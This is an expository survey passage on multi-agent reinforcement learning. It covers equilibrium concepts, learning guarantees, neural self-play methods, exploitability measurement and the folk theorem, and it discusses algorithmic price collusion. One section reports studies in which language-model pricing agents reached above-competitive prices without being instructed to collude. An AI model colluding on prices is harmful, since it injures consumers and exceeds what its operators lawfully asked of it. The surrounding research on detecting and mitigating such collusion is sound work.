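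Yorulmaz and colleagues tested the method on four small games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game. In all four, the gap fell within 1,000 episodes when the players knew their exact action values and within 500,000 when they learned from samples. The method can evidently work much faster than the bounds suggest, at least in small games.

They also adapt the argument of Foster and colleagues to discounted games. If End of the Line takes nearly exponential time, then for every fixed γ, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a sparse CCE whose error shrinks like a certain power of the game's size. Backward induction still finds a CCE that is not sparse, so the paper's conclusion is too broad when it describes the result as ruling out polynomial-time algorithms for CCEs in discounted games generally. The result does rule out polynomial time for independent low-regret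 learners at this accuracy, so the quasipolynomial method is of roughly the right order. A gap remains between the two bounds. It is also open whether a polynomial-time method exists if regret counts only deviations that depend on the state and step, not on the history.

### What ordinary learners converge to

D'Andrea and Light instead start from two standard kinds of reinforcement learning, actor-critic and policy-gradient methods, and ask what equilibrium condition the resulting play satisfies, even if the policies never converge.

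Their answer is the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium (Markov Bayes CCE). It is a probability distribution over states and stationary product policies, which one can picture as follows:

1. Chance draws a stationary product policy from a lottery, then draws a state according to how often play visits each state under that policy.
2. The players see the state but not the policy.
3. Each player either takes the action that the drawn policy prescribes or commits to a fixed action before seeing the prescription.
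4. From the next state onwards, everyone follows the drawn policy.

The distribution is a Markov Bayes CCE if no player gains, on average, by committing to a fixed action in any state that occurs with positive probability. In terms of advantages, this means that

E[Āᵢ(s, b) | s] ≤ 0

for every player i, every such state s and every action b, where the expectation is over the drawn policy. The word "Bayes" refers to what the players can infer about the policy from the state. With only one state, this is an ordinary CCE. If the lottery always draws the same policy and every state occurs, that policy is a Markov perfect equilibrium.

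The matching form of regret does not depend on how the other players would have learned. At each visit to a state, it measures what a player would have gained by changing only its current action, if everyone had then followed their current policies forever. For each player and state, it adds up these gains over all visits, finds the fixed action with the largest total, and counts that total if it is positive. The average of these totals over T steps goes to zero if the players have low regret in each state, measured by their own estimated action values, and accurately estimate the current joint policy's values. With N players, errors in these estimates add at most 2N times their average size.

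### A two-player investment game

D'Andrea and Light illustrate the idea with a two-player game. We can picture the players as firms in a market that is either weak or strong. Each firm gets a reward of 1 in a strong market and 0 in a weak one, and in either state it can invest at a cost of 1/2. A weak market becomes strong with probability 0 if neither firm invests, 1/3 if one does and 2/3 if both do. A strong market stays strong with probability 3/4 whatever the firms do. The discount factor is 4/5.

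No firm should invest in a strong market, because investing there has a cost and no effect. In a weak market, let firm 1 invest with probability x and firm 2 with probability y. Solving the value equations, the difference between firm 1's values in a strong and a weak market is

V₁(strong) − V₁(weak) = (1 + x/2) / (2/5 + 4(x + y)/15)

Investing raises the chance of a strong market by 1/3 and costs 1/2, so it is better than not investing by

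4/5 × 1/3 × [V₁(strong) − V₁(weak)] − 1/2 = (1 − 2y)/(6 + 4x + 4y)

This is positive exactly when y is below 1/2, so each firm wants to invest if the other probably won't. There are three Markov perfect equilibria, two in which only one firm invests and one in which each firm invests with probability 1/2. A correlated signal in each state adds no new investment probabilities, because the costs and transition probabilities depend only on how likely each firm is to invest.

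Suppose a lottery draws (x, y) = (2/3, 0) or (0, 2/3) with equal probability. The market is weak equally often under both policies, so firms that see a weak market learn nothing about which policy was drawn. The table gives firm 1's gain from committing to an action for one step in a weak market.

| Drawn policy | Gain from investing | Gain from not investing |
|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 0) | 1/26 | −2/26 |
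| (0, 2/3) | −1/26 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −1/26 |

Neither commitment gives a gain on average, and by symmetry the same holds for firm 2. The lottery is therefore a Markov Bayes CCE, and under it each firm invests in a weak market a third of the time. D'Andrea and Light calculate that the two firms' investment probabilities can add up to anything between 2/3 and 24/17 (about 1.41) in such equilibria, while they add up to 1 in all three Markov perfect equilibria.

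### What the notion gives up

A Markov Bayes CCE rules out only profitable deviations that last one step, and in the investment game a longer deviation is profitable. Suppose firm 1 decides before the draw to invest every time the market is weak. Starting from a weak market, it gains 0.115 if the draw is (2/3, 0) and loses 0.091 if it is (0, 2/3), an average gain of 0.012. The gains and losses from a one-step deviation cancel, but those from a permanent deviation don't, because the market is weak less often when firm 2 also invests, so firm 1 incurs the loss less often. The lottery is therefore not a CCE in the usual sense. Ordinary learners can reach a Markov Bayes CCE despite the hardness result of Foster and colleagues because it is a weaker requirement than the usual CCE.

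The equilibrium can also be worse for everyone. Each firm's expected value from a weak market is 0.96 under the lottery and 1.25 when both firms invest with probability 1/2.

Assuming only low regret in each state and accurate values does not narrow the set of possible outcomes. D'Andrea and Light prove that if play can move between all states, or runs in episodes that end at random, then for every Markov Bayes CCE some learning algorithm meets both requirements and approaches that equilibrium. A particular algorithm may approach a smaller set.

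### How fast they get there

The actor-critic version learns from one uninterrupted run. Each player sees the others' actions and keeps a table of values for joint actions, so the curse of multiagents returns. The average one-step gain falls like T^(−r) for any r below

1/(2N(d + 1) + 4)

where d is the largest number of moves needed to get from one state to another. In the investment game this limit is 1/12, so reaching a gain of 0.1 takes about 10¹² steps with other factors set to 1. For ten players and the same d, it is 1/44, and the number of steps is about 10⁴⁴. The proof needs this long because it waits for all the players to explore at the same moment, several times in a row, before it can count on a rare joint action occurring.

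The policy-gradient version is close to the one that Leonardos and colleagues used for potential games. Players see only their own rewards and update after each episode, and no assumption about reaching states is necessary. After E episodes, the players' one-step gains, averaged over all steps and added up over the players, are at most of order

N A^(3/2) √S / ((1 − γ) E^(1/3))

For ten players with five actions each, 100 states and γ = 0.9, a total gain of 0.1 takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ episodes, ignoring the constant factor. This is still very large, but it grows only with the cube of the number of players.

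### When many players make the problem easier

Averaging the action probabilities in each state does not always turn a Markov Bayes CCE into a stationary CCE. In the investment game, each firm would then invest with probability 1/3, and against such an opponent a firm does better by investing every time. Averaging changes the players' future values, and with two firms, each firm's action has a large effect on what happens next.

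The error becomes small if each player has little influence on the next state. In one of D'Andrea and Light's examples, N users share a resource that is either in good condition or degraded. Heavier average use makes the resource more likely to degrade and less likely to recover. Suppose γ = 0.9, every transition has a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and a change from no use to full use by everyone shifts these probabilities by at most 0.4. Under either learning method, the joint actions recorded in each state then approach a stationary CCE with an error of at most 2.57/N on the normalised scale. The policy-gradient method also requires a positive probability of starting in each state.

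With 100 users the error is at most 0.026. With two users the bound is 1.29, which is more than anyone could gain by deviating, so it guarantees nothing. These bounds do not contradict the PPAD-hardness of stationary CCEs, because the hardness proofs use games in which one of two players can determine the next state.

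## Games too large for tables

Most of the learning methods described so far keep a table with separate numbers for every state. This works for the 760 boards of Littman's soccer game, but not for Generals.io, an online strategy game played with armies on a grid of up to 23 × 23 = 529 cells, each holding any number of units. For such games, researchers replace the table with a neural network, a function with adjustable weights. A value network computes action values from a description of the state, and a policy network computes action probabilities. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses a network with about 15 million weights, which also lets experience on one board influence play on similar boards.

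### What happens to the guarantees

The proofs for tables assume that a player can change its entry for one state without changing the others. In a network, correcting the value of one state also changes the values of other states, possibly for the worse. Policies have the same problem. If the network represents two states similarly, the player has to act similarly in both, so even the best policy that the network can represent may be far from a best response.

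Value iteration tolerates small errors. If each round applies Shapley's operator with an error of at most δ in every state, the values end up within δ/(1 − γ) of the true ones. But a program can only check the error in states it visits. In *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, Becker and Sunberg (2025) bound how such errors build up when training states come from a fixed distribution, but the version they run takes its states from self-play and has no such guarantee.

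Stronger results exist for simpler functions. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study players who imitate an expert equilibrium. They assume that each player's rewards and transition probabilities, averaged over the expert opponent's actions, are linear in d known features. This makes the action values linear too. If the learner can ask the expert what to do in any state, the number of examples it needs depends on d and not on the number of states. A table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair, which gives d = 3,800 for soccer.

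*Reinforcement Learning* notes that some methods for general networks provably need few samples. But they must search for the most optimistic policy that fits the data, which is too hard to compute in practice.

### Estimating the gap with a trained opponent

Computing the equilibrium gap exactly requires computing a best response, which is infeasible in a game as large as Generals.io. Researchers instead freeze the policy and train an opponent, called an exploiter, to beat it, as Littman did with his challengers. The exploiter's expected reward is a lower bound on what a best response would earn, because no opponent can do better than a best response.

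*Reinforcement Learning* shows how far such an estimate can fall below the true value. Its exploiters reached −0.027 and −0.082 against exact equilibria of two small random games, where the true value is 0. Training an exploiter for longer can also reveal more weaknesses. In the Atari game Double Dunk, a policy that looked safe after 10,000 episodes of exploiter training no longer did after 50,000.

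The bound applies to the exploiter's expected reward, and a measured average can exceed that expected reward by luck. The thesis reports the highest point of each exploiter's smoothed learning curve, which biases the result towards lucky stretches. Freezing the best exploiter and playing new games would remove this bias.

In games of moderate size, a computer can still find the exact best response. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) do this in 30 to 90 seconds for most of their test games, which have between 6 and 27 million decision situations. They measure exploitability, the average of the two players' gaps. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, exploitability is 0 at equilibrium and 1 if a best response always wins.

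### Plain self-play

In plain self-play, one network plays both sides. The usual learning rule is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method:

1. Play a batch of games with the current policy on both sides.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action taken, using the rewards that followed it.
3. Make actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far each probability can move in one update.
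4. Add a bonus for randomising, discard the games and start again.

Without enough regularisation, the players' policies can cycle around the equilibrium, as in matching pennies. In *GARIP* (2026), unregularised self-play with small networks reached an exploitability of 0.373 in Kuhn poker, a three-card game with one round of betting. Fictitious play with exact best responses reached 0.043.

*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of PPO. One used the standard bonus for randomising. The other mainly penalised the policy for moving away from a second network, whose weights were a running average of the policy's past weights. For each version and game, they tried 700 settings with three runs each, then measured the exact exploitability of the best setting over 24 runs. The last column shows the exploitability of the averaged network.

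| Game | Standard bonus | Averaged network |
|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs | 0.240 | 0.249 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game) | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.683 | 0.105 |

In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, a player has four moves to reach the square for its chosen action and forfeits if it doesn't get there. Only a few of the 5⁴ = 625 move sequences succeed. The standard bonus pulls the policy towards all moves equally, including those that lead to a forfeit, and players trained with it made little progress for about 7 million steps. The running average shifts away from forfeiting as the policy does, so it can keep the policy varied among useful actions. Learning with the running average converged within 2 million steps.

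Self-play also works in much larger games. Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io program for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against its current policy, with a reward that depended only on winning or losing. They too kept a running average of the weights, but used it only to choose the final policy. From early in training, the averaged policy was stronger than the latest one by a mean of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59 percent of games. It beat the player regarded by the community as the best ever by 189 games to 67. But this match is a weak test of how exploitable the policy is, because an opponent trained against the frozen policy might win more than the human's 26 percent of games.

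### Policy-space response oracles

A policy that beats the latest opponent may lose to an earlier one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, therefore keep all the old policies:

1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Play every pair of policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Solve this table as a matrix game. The solution is a mix of policies for each player.
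4. Train a new policy for each player against an opponent who draws a policy from its mix before each game.
5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock. The best response is paper, and in the game restricted to rock and paper, both players choose paper. The best response to paper is scissors. Once the population contains all three policies, the equilibrium is to play each with probability 1/3, which no new policy can beat. One round earlier, paper was an equilibrium within the population but had the worst possible exploitability in the full game.

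If the best responses are exact and no player gains by switching to one, the mix is an equilibrium of the full game. When the responses are trained, failing to find an improvement does not prove that none exists. Each round also requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, and the method may need many rounds.

Fictitious play can be slow for the same reason. Rudolph and colleagues ran it with exact best responses on a 3 × 3 version of Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. In this version, players cannot see each other's stones and lose their turn if they try an occupied cell. After 512 rounds, the exploitability of fictitious play was still 0.193, compared with 0.001 for a table-based method that minimises regret in every situation.

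They then compared PSRO, a neural version of fictitious play and two other specialised methods with three ordinary policy-gradient methods, including PPO, in 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. For PSRO on the same Hex game, half of the 50 settings had an exploitability of 1, and only about a tenth were below 0.75. Training each new policy for longer made the results worse, probably because fewer rounds then fitted into 10 million steps. One of the policy-gradient methods had an exploitability of about 0.20 on this game, but that figure is a lower bound because it comes from a trained opponent.

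None of the specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods in the exact measurements. Past studies may have underrated the policy-gradient methods by using too little regularisation. The best weights for the randomising bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, while common software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. PSRO did find an equilibrium in some runs of the Hex variant in which a player who tries an occupied cell may try again. The first player has a deterministic policy that always wins that variant, so PSRO does not need a complicated mix of policies from its population.

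This is good evidence for trying tuned self-play first, but it doesn't show that PSRO is inferior in general. Four of the five games were similar, the test covered only the original version of PSRO, and all the methods might have improved with more training. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that ordinary methods can be improved. Its modified policy-gradient method had at least 15 percent lower exact exploitability than PPO and similar baselines, while using about 5 percent more computation.

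### Nash-DQN and its exploiter

PSRO treats a whole policy as a single action in a matrix game. Nash-DQN instead solves a matrix game in each state, as minimax-Q does, but replaces the table of action values with a network Q(s, a, b). *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method.

1. In each state, the players usually draw their actions from an equilibrium of the matrix Q(s, ·, ·), and sometimes act at random to explore.
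2. They store the state, both actions, the reward and the next state s′.
3. The program draws a batch of stored steps. For each step it computes the target r + γ val(Q⁻(s′, ·, ·)), where Q⁻ is an older copy of the network.
4. It adjusts the weights to bring Q(s, a, b) closer to the target. From time to time, it replaces the older copy with the current network.

The older copy keeps the targets from moving at every update. Solving the matrix games takes a considerable part of the running time, because the program must solve one for every stored step in every batch. On a laptop, the solver in *Reinforcement Learning* takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a six-by-six game.

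A second version, Nash-DQN-Exploiter, adds a network Q̃ that estimates the main player's value against a best response. If x is the main player's equilibrium mix in the next state, the target for Q̃ is

r + γ min over b of Σ x(a) Q̃⁻(s′, a, b)

where Q̃⁻ is an older copy of Q̃. During training, the opponent picks the action that looks worst for the main player according to Q̃. This leads play into states where the main player is weak, so it gets more practice there.

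The thesis compares these methods on random Markov games and six video games. Each method trained for 50,000 episodes, and the exploiters then trained for 30,000 episodes in the random games and 10,000 in the video games. The table shows the exploiter's best smoothed reward. The random game in the table has six states, six actions per player and six steps. The video game columns show only the best model for each method.

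| Method | Random game | Boxing | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | 1.239 | 99.5 | 4.2 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.379 | 24.5 | 4.2 |
| PSRO | 0.569 | 66.9 | 4.7 |
| Nash-DQN | 0.017 | −90.3 | −3.3 |
| Nash-DQN-Exploiter | 0.071 | 28.3 | −1.5 |

The large positive numbers are convincing evidence of weakness. In Boxing, alternating best responses sometimes produced a player that hid in a corner. This worked until an exploiter learned to find it.

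The negative numbers are much harder to interpret. These video games are symmetric, so an opponent could score 0 on average by copying the frozen policy. An exploiter that loses by 90 points is therefore at least 90 points worse than a best response. The result shows only that this exploiter has trouble beating Nash-DQN's policy, which may still be far from equilibrium.

The dedicated exploiter lowered the estimate in only two of the eight games tested. The "self-play" in the thesis consists of alternating best responses, not tuned policy-gradient self-play, and Rudolph and colleagues did not test Nash-DQN. Neither study therefore shows whether Nash-DQN or tuned policy-gradient self-play is better when players see the full state.

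Becker and Sunberg also solve a matrix game in each state, but they search several steps ahead before every move and use a value network only where the search stops. At each point in the search, the players repeatedly update their mixed strategies, choosing each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret. In a pursuit game and a satellite-tracking game, both with continuous states, the learned networks generally improved the search.

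### Games with hidden information

Chess, shogi and Go are turn-based Markov games in which both players see the whole board. AlphaZero, the program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reached a superhuman level in all three within 24 hours by combining self-play with search.

Many other well-known game-playing systems play games that don't fit the Markov game model, because the players don't see the full state. In poker, the opponent draws conclusions from a bet, so the value of betting with a strong hand depends on how often the same player would have bet with a weak one. One therefore can't solve a separate matrix game for each state. Generals.io hides most of the opponent's territory, and Straka and colleagues model it as a partially observable stochastic game. Kuhn poker and the Hex variants also hide information,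 so results for them are only indirect evidence about Markov games.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a program for Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the types of their pieces. Earlier methods for Texas hold'em could account for all 1,326 possible hands, but Stratego has more than 10³³ piece configurations. The program therefore trains a network to predict the hidden pieces, samples arrangements from that network, and plays out candidate moves in each. It beat the most decorated human player with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, after training that cost a few thousand dollars.

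### Language models as players

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models by self-play in games formulated as two-player zero-sum Markov games. A state is the complete context of the game, and an action is a complete response, including the model's written reasoning. One model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Because one side may have an advantage, the training compares each result with the average result for that game and side.

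Training took 400 steps of 128 samples each on eight graphics processors. It raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5 percent. Playing only Kuhn poker raised the score to 43.4 percent, and imitating 25,000 expert games raised it to 39.7 percent. The model's average win rate across six games against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rose from 18.7 to 59.5 percent. An instruction-tuned model without this game training won 57.6 percent.

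Liu and colleagues do not measure exploitability. The model won between 50.9 and 52.3 percent of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, so the two were about equally strong, but both could still have been far from equilibrium. Exploitability could have been computed exactly for Kuhn poker, where each player has only six decision situations and therefore 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies to check.

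## Memory, cooperation and which equilibrium is reached

A small equilibrium gap shows that players are close to some equilibrium, but not which one. Games with mixed interests can have several stationary equilibria, as the farmers' canal game did. If players can react to each other's past actions, there are usually many more equilibria, including some in which players cooperate because each expects to be punished otherwise.

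### A rule that remembers

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. If the same players repeat the game forever, the result is a Markov game with one state. Under stationary policies, nothing a player does now affects what the other does later, so each player's best response is always to defect, and mutual defection is the only stationary equilibrium for any discount factor γ.

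Suppose instead that both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. This rule is called grim trigger. A player who follows it gets 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 once and at most 1 per round afterwards, so following the rule is at least as good when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever and does best by defecting too. Grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium when γ ≥ 1/2.

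Grim trigger depends on history, but it becomes a stationary policy if the state includes the last joint action. The game then has four states, so a deterministic stationary policy is a list of four actions. The players treat the first round as if both had just cooperated. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) uses the same four-state construction to describe two firms that choose between a high and a low price. Here are four deterministic stationary policies for the payoffs above, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

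| Policy, if both players use it | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only this player defected | Both defected | Markov perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | for any γ |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | if γ ≥ 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | never |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C | never |

Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, is a Nash equilibrium from a cooperative start if γ ≥ 2/3. It is not an equilibrium from every state, because if both players have just defected, a patient player does better by cooperating once. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round. The defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, and discounting makes the loss smaller than the gain.

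The physical situation is the same whether the model has one state or four. The modeller chooses whether to include past actions in the state, and that choice determines whether cooperation can be a stationary equilibrium.

### The folk theorem

Patient players can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose Column cooperates in every round while Row defects in every second round, and any departure from this pattern leads to mutual defection forever. Row averages 4 per round and Column only 1.5. Column still does better by complying if γ is at least about 0.843, because departing would leave it with 1 per round from then on.

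The general result is called a folk theorem. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* traces the first versions, for repeated games, to the 1970s. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the result to games with several states. It uses two definitions, both in terms of average reward per round:

- A combination of payoffs is feasible if some joint behaviour produces it, possibly with the help of a shared random draw.
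- A player's minmax payoff is the lowest level to which the others can hold that player when it responds as well as it can.

Under the theorem, as γ approaches 1, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least its minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax payoff is 1, so a player's average payoff can be anything from 1 to about 4.33. Peski and Wiseman explain that players must also be patient relative to how fast the state changes.

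The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the players see the state and one another's actions. The feasible payoffs and the minmax payoffs must not depend, in the limit, on the starting state. The set of payoffs that the theorem describes must also have a non-empty interior, which for two players means that it covers an area and not just a line. This makes it possible to reward one player without also rewarding the other.

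The condition on starting states holds if the game is irreducible, meaning that no single player can prevent play from reaching any given state (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009, *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*). The keep-or-send game is not irreducible. Player 2 can secure 1 per round if it starts with the ball, but nothing if player 1 starts with the ball and keeps it, so player 2's minmax payoff depends on the starting state. A more extreme failure is a prisoner's dilemma that is played once, after which play stays forever in a state where nobody has a choice. Nobody can be punished later for defecting, so patience does not help sustain cooperation.

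Whether a game is irreducible also depends on how its states are defined. The prisoner's dilemma is trivially irreducible when written with one state, but not when written with four, because a player who always defects prevents a return to mutual cooperation. Fudenberg and Yamamoto therefore recommend using the smallest state space that describes the game.

Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2011), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, extended the theorem to players who see the state and a public signal but not one another's actions. Two further conditions replace direct observation: each of a player's actions must have a statistically distinct effect on the signal and the next state, and for any two players, some joint behaviour must make it possible to tell whose deviation caused an unusual pattern of signals and states.

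In an example from the 2009 version by Hörner and colleagues, only one of two players acts in each round. That player can make a selfish choice, which gives both players 1, or a generous one, which gives the acting player nothing and the other player 3. The other player sees only who acts next. If the choice has no effect on who acts next, the other player cannot detect selfishness, and the only equilibrium payoff is 1 each. If the turn passes to the other player with probability 0.9 after a selfish choice and 0.1 after a generous one, patient players can get close to 1.5 each.

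For patient players, equilibrium alone rarely predicts a single outcome. Predicting one also requires a theory of how the players reach an equilibrium, or evidence of which one they reach.

### Pricing algorithms that remember

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which simulated a market where two firms set prices with independent Q-learning. In every round, each firm chose one of 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the monopoly price maximises the firms' total profit. The products were similar but not identical, so a firm with a higher price lost only some of its customers.

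The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each firm could learn to respond to a price cut. Each firm's table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The firms began by choosing prices at random, and the probability of a random price then fell slowly towards zero. Each run continued until neither firm's policy had changed for 100,000 periods, and every setting had 1,000 runs.

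The researchers measured the profit gain, which is 0 percent at competitive profits and 100 percent at monopoly profits. It averaged between 70 and 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and 85 percent in the setting they studied most closely. Den Boer and colleagues put competitive and monopoly profits at 0.223 and 0.338 per firm and period, so an 85 percent gain is a profit of about 0.32.

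| Change to the main setting | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| none | 85% |
| γ = 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 16% |
| three firms | 64% |
| four firms | 56% |
| random demand, smaller or larger shocks | 80% or 70% |
| one firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |

The effect of γ fits the theory. In this market, grim trigger can support monopoly prices only if γ is at least about 0.4. Most of the 16 percent at γ = 0.35 could come from the coarse price grid, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available price gives 12 percent. Firms without memory also priced almost competitively.

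To check whether the high prices were a mistake that a smarter firm would exploit, Calvano and colleagues computed each firm's exact best response to the other's final policy. In about half of the runs, both firms were playing best responses along the path of play, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 percent. The final policies were very rarely equilibria from all 225 states.

They also forced one firm to cut its price for one period, then let both follow their learned policies. The other firm cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the other firm's price fell by about 13 percent, to 1.54, and the forced cut reduced the first firm's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. In more than 95 percent of cases, even the price cut with the largest immediate gain was unprofitable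 once the other firm responded. Grim trigger, which punishes a price cut forever, never appeared. While both firms are exploring, one of them will soon cut its price by chance, and grim trigger would then trap them in low prices.

### Slow exploration and other objections

Den Boer and colleagues object first to the time scale. With γ = 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods contributes at most 0.1 percent of a firm's discounted profit, but the algorithms took between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. During the first 165 periods, the algorithms set almost every price at random. Their early profits were above the competitive level only because most of the available prices were above the competitive price. With a price grid centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn 0.172 per period, less than the competitive profit.

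Their second objection is that a response to a price cut need not be part of an equilibrium. They reduced the market to two prices, so that each firm has only 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies and every equilibrium can be listed. The three equilibria are always charging the low price, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium here because a price cut gains less than in the table above. Of 1,000 runs, 41 percent ended with both firms using win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent with grim trigger and 3.6 percent with the low price. The other 53 percent did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both firms were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, so much of the high pricing occurred in runs that did not end in an equilibrium.

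A pair of policies can also pass the price-cut test without being an equilibrium. Suppose firm 2 punishes a cut by firm 1 for one period, and firm 1 joins in, but firm 1 never responds to a cut by firm 2. If the researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price, prices fall and recover as they should, but firm 2 could undercut firm 1 forever. This objection is weaker against the original experiment, because Calvano and colleagues also computed best responses and found that the learned policies earned only slightly less.

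The result depends on slow exploration. In the two-price market, 46 percent of runs reached one of the two punishing equilibria. That share fell to 16 percent when exploration faded ten times as fast, and to 1 percent when it faded a hundred times as fast. This is partly because these equilibria do not exist while the firms explore a lot. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only after the probability of a random price drops below 0.29, since a firm gains little from cooperating with a rival whose prices are mostly random.

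The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that collusion requires both firms to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, although a simple alternative rule outperforms that algorithm. This much coordination suggests that the firms would need an explicit agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply to a related criticism. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had found high prices even among algorithms that had no memory or cared only about the current period, and so could not sustain those prices through the threat of punishment. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms explored: they started with action values that were far too high and tried a new price whenever the current one earned less than expected. They compared this method with random exploration in a market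 where firms sell identical products, each unit costs 1 to produce and buyers pay up to 2.

| | Optimistic starting values | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | prices well above cost | lowest price above cost |
| Memory, γ near 0 | high prices | competitive prices |
| Memory, high γ | high prices | more than 80% of monopoly profit |

With random exploration, prices were high only where punishment can sustain them in theory, and rivals punished an algorithm that was forced to cut its price. Calvano and colleagues call this genuine collusion, and they call high prices that arise without memory or patience spurious collusion. Algorithms that update the values of all prices at once are less prone to spurious collusion, but they need information about the market to work out what the other prices would have earned.

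This answers the charge that all the high prices are errors, but not the objection that learning takes too long. Firms could train their algorithms in a simulator first. In the 2020 experiment, however, when firms that had finished learning met new partners, their profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. They then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that can still mean tens of thousands of periods. The reply also cites work by Frick in which actor-critic algorithms learned to collude much faster than Q-learning, so the slowness may be due to Q-learning rather than collusion.

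### Language models as sellers

A language model needs no long training in a particular market because it is already trained and takes instructions in ordinary language. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that Sara Fish and colleagues called the first to test whether such models collude on prices without being told to. Fish and colleagues found that the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected those prices.

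Studying identical sellers may make collusion look easier than it is. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real firms use models with different abilities, instructions and information, and update them at different times. The study combines a theory of repeated pricing with experiments that vary such differences one at a time. Differences in discount factor could matter, for example. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player has γ = 0.9 and the other has γ = 0.4, grim trigger is no longer an equilibrium, because the second player would rather defect and take 5 now than keep cooperating.

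Genuine collusion is also harder to distinguish from spurious collusion when the sellers are language models. A Q-learner's table contains its whole policy, so a computer can find the exact best response to it. A language model's response can depend on everything in its context, including its instructions, and researchers have to infer its policy from samples of its behaviour.

### Learning to influence another learner

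The pricing algorithms treat their rivals as part of the environment. In opponent shaping, a player instead takes into account that its own policy affects what the other player learns.

The first well-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the players' policies, and suppose player 2 is about to take the gradient step η∇₂V₂. This step will change player 1's value by about η∇₂V₂ · ∇₂V₁. Player 1 can influence the step through θ₁, so it adds a term to its ordinary gradient:

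θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₁∇₂V₂) ∇₂V₁]

Here ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1 would benefit from a change in player 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1's policy changes the direction of player 2's update.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the added term helps cooperation only if the players have memory. Without memory, player 2 gains 1 by defecting against a defector and 2 by defecting against a cooperator. Cooperation by player 1 would therefore make defection more attractive to player 2, so the added term pushes player 1 further towards defecting.

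Now let player 1 defect in the first round and after every defection by player 2, and cooperate with probability x after player 2 has cooperated. Let player 2 cooperate with probability y in every round. Their values, normalised to a per-round average, are

V₁ = 1 + 4y − γxy(1 + y)
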